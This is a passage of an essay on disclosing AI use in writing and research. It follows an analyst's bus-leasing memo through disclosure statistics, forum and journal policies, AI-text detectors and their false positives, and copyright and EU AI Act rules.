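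The levels are also hard to apply consistently. Xexéo wrote the proposal with a model and rates it E3, saying he fully reviewed its conceptual structure and main claims. But his definitions assign E2 to a review of selected aspects. He rates the surviving record of the work T2 in one place and T3 in another. The memo's Generation level could be G2, G3 or G5, depending on whether a 150-word note counts as a detailed prompt and whether web searches count as a designed process. Xexéo acknowledges that nobody has tested whether different people would assign the same levels.

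### A statement for the bus memo

The analyst could tell her manager more in about 110 words of ordinary prose:

> I used Claude Opus 5.5 with web search on 2 December. The recommendation to lease and both reasons for it are mine. The workshop manager told me that nobody there is trained to service electric buses. Everything else came from the model, including nearly all the wording, the choice of sources, the section on other cities, and the eight-year lease in the cost comparison. I haven't decided whether eight years is right. I read all 12 pages, compared the 12 starred claims with their sources, and corrected two. I didn't check the other 48 claims. I have kept the transcript and my notes, and I answer for the whole memo.

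The words "everything else" matter because the analyst can name only the model decisions she noticed. If she had missed the eight-year lease, the statement would still attribute it to the model, and the manager would know not to treat it as her choice.

Authors will be most reluctant to write the line about unchecked claims, but it saves the manager the most time because it shows him which 48 claims nobody has checked. If authors get into more trouble for admitting gaps than for keeping quiet, they will stop including that line.

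He can also test the statement by picking three of the 12 starred claims at random and asking for the notes she made when she checked them. If she had checked only six, there would be a 9% chance that all three were among them.

At an October 2026 panel of editors, reported in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), Glickman said that even an honest author may struggle to reconstruct where her own reasoning ended after repeated exchanges with a model. That fits the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, in which people usually claimed a chatbot's idea as their own once they had written the sentence themselves. The analyst should therefore write the disclosure statement from her notes, on the day she finishes.

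A form can help authors remember what to include. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) presents one, based on the view that disclosure is a demanding task rather than a formality. According to Xexéo, its evaluation found that structured disclosure can make statements more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

### How often people disclose

He and Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found an explicit disclosure of AI use in 76 of them, or about one in 1,000. They also found no significant difference in the growth of AI writing between journals with a policy and journals without one.

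Authors disclose AI use more often when they submit a manuscript than in the published paper. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, which found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use in submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals. At JAMA Network, the most common use was correcting or refining language, at 68%. The rates may be higher because authors answer a direct question on the submission form, while He and Bu could count only statements in published papers.

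These figures don't measure dishonesty directly. Some authors didn't use AI, and some journals don't ask authors to disclose grammar correction. But the shortfall is too large for these reasons to explain fully. If only a tenth of the 75,000 papers had used AI in ways their journals ask authors to disclose, 76 disclosure statements would still mean that 99% of those papers lacked one.

When few authors disclose AI use, a missing statement is almost no evidence that a person worked alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 papers involved AI, and 5 of those 500 (1%) include a disclosure statement. Of the 995 papers without one, 495 involved AI, which is still just under half.

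### What disclosure costs the author

Authors have reason to expect a penalty for disclosing AI use. IBM Research reports that the company's software developers were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant but were reluctant to. Some felt they would be embarrassed if their colleagues knew. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals rarely explain how they evaluate disclosures, so an author may fear that a disclosure will lower a polished manuscript's score.

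Experiments partly support this fear, but the effect depends on the setting. Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, cites a study in which readers rated creative writing less favourably when they believed AI had helped to write it. AI labels also made headlines seem less accurate, while readers of research abstracts reported more trust when they knew a model's role. These experiments don't show how a referee would treat a manuscript with an AI disclosure, and Turner points out that the creative writing study was not about peer review.

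Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can give authors a reason to hide it. Suppose disclosure lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by five percentage points, and getting caught hiding AI use hurts an author ten times as much as that reduction. She then benefits from hiding it unless her chance of getting caught is above 10%. A good detector could catch a model's wording that often, but it could hardly do so for a model's arguments rewritten in the author's own words, so a rule requiring authors to disclose where their ideas came from relies almost entirely on honesty.

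Writers and readers also disagree about what needs disclosing. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) asked people to judge imaginary cases, some from the reader's side and some from the writer's. Readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When the writer had used AI with little intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. With the eight-year lease, for example, the manager wants to know about the term because the analyst never meant to choose it, and the analyst may not think to mention it for the same reason.

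### Two forums, two kinds of label

LessWrong asks authors to mark passages written by a model. Its original guideline was to spend at least one minute reading and editing every 50 words of AI-assisted text (two hours for a 6,000-word memo), to include nothing unverified, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the style rule amounted to a ban, which the moderators admit they enforced "very inconsistently" on existing users.

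The newer policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put a model's text in a block that shows the model's name. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. The rule doesn't cover light corrections, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help but put in her own words. Software rejects posts, including those by established authors, if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold for AI text.

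The bus memo would be one long block, including the analyst's own recommendation. If she had asked a chatbot for a typical lease term and typed the sentence herself, it would need no block. This fits the moderators' reason for the rule, that readers should be able to ask an author about any sentence she presents as her own. But the rule doesn't help a reader who wants to know who thought of the eight-year lease term.

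Several authors objected. Neel Nanda expected readers to take a block as a sign that they could skip the text, and worried that the rule covered four of his popular posts. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the site's detector had scored them all at zero. Another commenter wrote that good writing by a person and a model together almost never divides neatly into blocks. The design also confused one reader, who saw the different typeface and thought the model had written only the paragraph with its name on it.

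The EA Forum (2026), a site for discussing effective altruism, first relied on authors to disclose AI writing. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary statements. Others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had substantially edited it and stood by it. Meanwhile, the moderators had been checking posts with the AI detector Pangram and had found it "remarkably accurate".

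On 3 July 2026 the forum dropped manual disclosure. Software now gives each post one of four results based on its Pangram score: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands because they don't want to depend on exact scores, and they set the cutoffs so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while the post is a draft and can dispute it with the moderators.

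Automatic labels treat honest and dishonest authors alike, which self-disclosure couldn't do, but they describe only the words. In the comments on the forum's policy, one user argued that this misses the worst cases, such as a person who accepts a model's faulty research and writes it up in her own words. Another replied that votes can deal with bad reasoning, but that readers can't tell whether they are talking to a person and have a right to know. A forum that exists for conversation can reasonably choose the second view, but a manager who has to approve a memo needs disclosure that covers the research and reasoning behind it.

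### Journals that require disclosure and one that doesn't

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) doesn't ask authors to disclose AI used only as a writing tool. If they used AI to conduct the research, they must report it as a method. The journal's editor, Harlan Krumholz, explained the decision in a 2026 editorial, and two scientists have defended it.

*The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (Cademartiri, 2026) argues that nobody can draw a reproducible line between minor editing and substantial rewriting. It also argues that an invented reference is equally bad whether it came from ChatGPT or an exhausted researcher, so editors should ask whether the authors understand the science and have verified the claims. It adds that disclosure can be unfair to non-native English speakers, who have to label help that native speakers may not need.

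Turner adds that a rule nobody can enforce burdens only the people who follow it, since dishonest authors leave the disclosure box empty. He still requires his students to disclose AI use because he wants to know what they practised. But after reading many of their statements, he is increasingly unsure how much he can infer about what a student learned, even from an accurate one.

RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA's August 2026 guidance, by contrast, requires specific disclosure and prohibits using AI to generate references, opinion pieces and letters.

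Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, presents the case for disclosure on behalf of JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals. A useful disclosure states what the tool did, where the authors applied it and who verified the results, so that referees know where to spend their limited time. Leung agrees with JACC that the use of AI in the research itself should be reported in the methods section, so they disagree mainly about help with writing. JACC has a point there, since few referees would read a paper differently because a model had shortened its sentences. But help with writing can also change the meaning, as Abdulhai and colleagues found when models corrected students' grammar.

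The question is more urgent in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of those were obvious, but the others were harder to recognise. One of these received positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

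SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer says the rule was so vague that it was nearly useless. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to help. In one reply to the referees, the authors admitted that a model had written their entire paper and that they had never read it.

Kretschmer wants detailed disclosure to be mandatory, and his own essay includes a good example. It states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. He doesn't expect disclosure to solve everything. The authors who never read their paper could have lied. But if the form had asked who checked the proofs, they would have had to either admit that nobody had or make a specific false statement, and a conference can punish a false statement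 more easily than a bad paper.

The two positions suit different kinds of reviewing. Referees who examine all the evidence lose little by not knowing how the authors wrote the text. SODA's referees need to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages, so they depend on the authors to have checked the rest. The manager with one afternoon for 60 claims depends on the author's checks in the same way.

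### Reviewers who decline

Some reviewers are no longer waiting for their journals to set rules on AI-generated writing. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites them to decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Reviewers normally assume that authors chose their claims and will defend them, but they have less reason to assume this about such papers. Because reviewers are volunteers and in short supply, they may choose to spend their time on papers where the authors' involvement is clearer.

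Hullman and Siddiq concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. They don't want journals to accept or reject papers based on it, and they don't excuse reviewers who upload confidential manuscripts to a detector. They want to push journals to find better assurance of this involvement before sending papers out for review.

A reviewer needs much less evidence to decline to review a paper that seems AI-written than an editor needs to reject it, because declining accuses nobody and the journal can ask someone else. But if many reviewers did this, they would penalize authors who think for themselves and have a model write or translate the text, and they would miss papers in which a person has written up a model's argument.

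### What evidence each rule needs

A rule is enforceable only if someone can find out whether a person broke it. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) give the example of two referees at a conference that lets them use AI to correct their language but not to delegate their judgment. The first writes a full review and has a model correct the English. The second pastes the confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, then writes every word of the review himself. Only the second has broken the rules, but a detector would be more likely to flag the first.

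Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore want organisations to ask whether the evidence fits a permitted way of working better than a prohibited one, rather than whether a text is AI-written. The answer for the same text can change with the rule. At the 2026 machine-learning conferences, for example, authors had to declare routine language editing at ICLR but not at NeurIPS.

For the rules in this section, the necessary evidence varies widely.

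| Rule | What somebody has to find out | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-written posts (EA Forum) | Whether a model wrote the words | The finished text and a detector |
| Put a model's text in blocks (LessWrong) | Which passages a model wrote or heavily edited | The editing history, or roughly the text |
| Report AI used in the research (JACC) | What a model did to the data or analysis | Code, data files and session logs |
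| State who verified the results (JMIR) | Whether that person did the checks | Her notes, and a few repeated checks |
| Referees may not delegate their judgment | Whether the referee formed an opinion of his own | His draft or notes from before he used a model |
| Referees may not use outside chatbots | Where the manuscript went | Logs from an approved tool, which don't cover other tools |

Only the first rule fits what a detector measures. For the others, organisations have to collect evidence during the work, which can be intrusive. NeurIPS limits this intrusion by allowing referees to use only a model it provides, and only on certain papers. The conference can then log that use without monitoring anyone's computer.

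Some cases remain unclear even with a full log. A referee may write a few critical notes and have a model expand them into a review, which can preserve his judgment or add criticisms he never had. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that a conference name such cases in advance and respond by asking for disclosure rather than punishing the referee.

They also want organisations to decide, before seeing any cases, how many innocent people they are willing to accuse. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions and 1% of authors broke the rule. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant authors would flag 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones.

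The 1% false positive rate has to hold for everyone who followed the rule, including people who used AI in a permitted way. But Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays that a model had only lightly corrected. If a quarter of the 19,800 compliant authors had corrected their papers like this and the same rate applied, the detector would flag about 2,700 people for something the rule allows.

A flag should therefore start a conversation. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of responses that require increasingly strong evidence: no action, a request for clarification, a structured disclosure, a review by a person, and a sanction. The accused person should see what the organisation tested and how often the test is wrong. They haven't yet tested how much decisions improve when reviewers have notes and logs as well as the text, but much of the proposal works without a detector. The transport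 authority could adopt the statement above as its rule, ask for notes on three random claims, and send the memo back if the analyst has none.

### Where the law requires a separation

American copyright law gives authors a reason to keep track of who wrote which words. The US Copyright Office doesn't consider prompts alone enough for copyright protection. As Xexéo summarises its position, protection depends on sufficient human authorship and control over the expression. A person can still have rights in her own contributions, including her changes to a model's output. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

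The US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires anyone applying to register a work to describe what a person contributed and to exclude any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. An author who kept no record may be unable to do this accurately a year later.

Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so the legal division between the analyst's work and the model's differs from the manager's. The analyst's recommendation and her two reasons are her most important contributions to the memo, but copyright doesn't protect them because they are ideas. She would have a stronger copyright claim to a paragraph about the eight-year lease if she had written it herself, even though the model suggested the term.

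Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. A text is exempt if it has undergone either human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. He and Do point out that rules of this kind don't specify how to disclose AI's part in work that a person and a model produced together over many rounds.

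If a European transport authority put the bus memo on its website, the exception would apply as long as somebody had reviewed the text and the authority took editorial responsibility for it. The memo would then need no label, however much of it the model had written. In this respect the act resembles JACC's policy. But Article 50 doesn't say how thorough the review must be. "Review" could mean comparing every claim with its source, or reading 12 pages and finding nothing odd. The authority would be wise to keep the analyst's statement and notes in case it has to show how she reviewed the memo.
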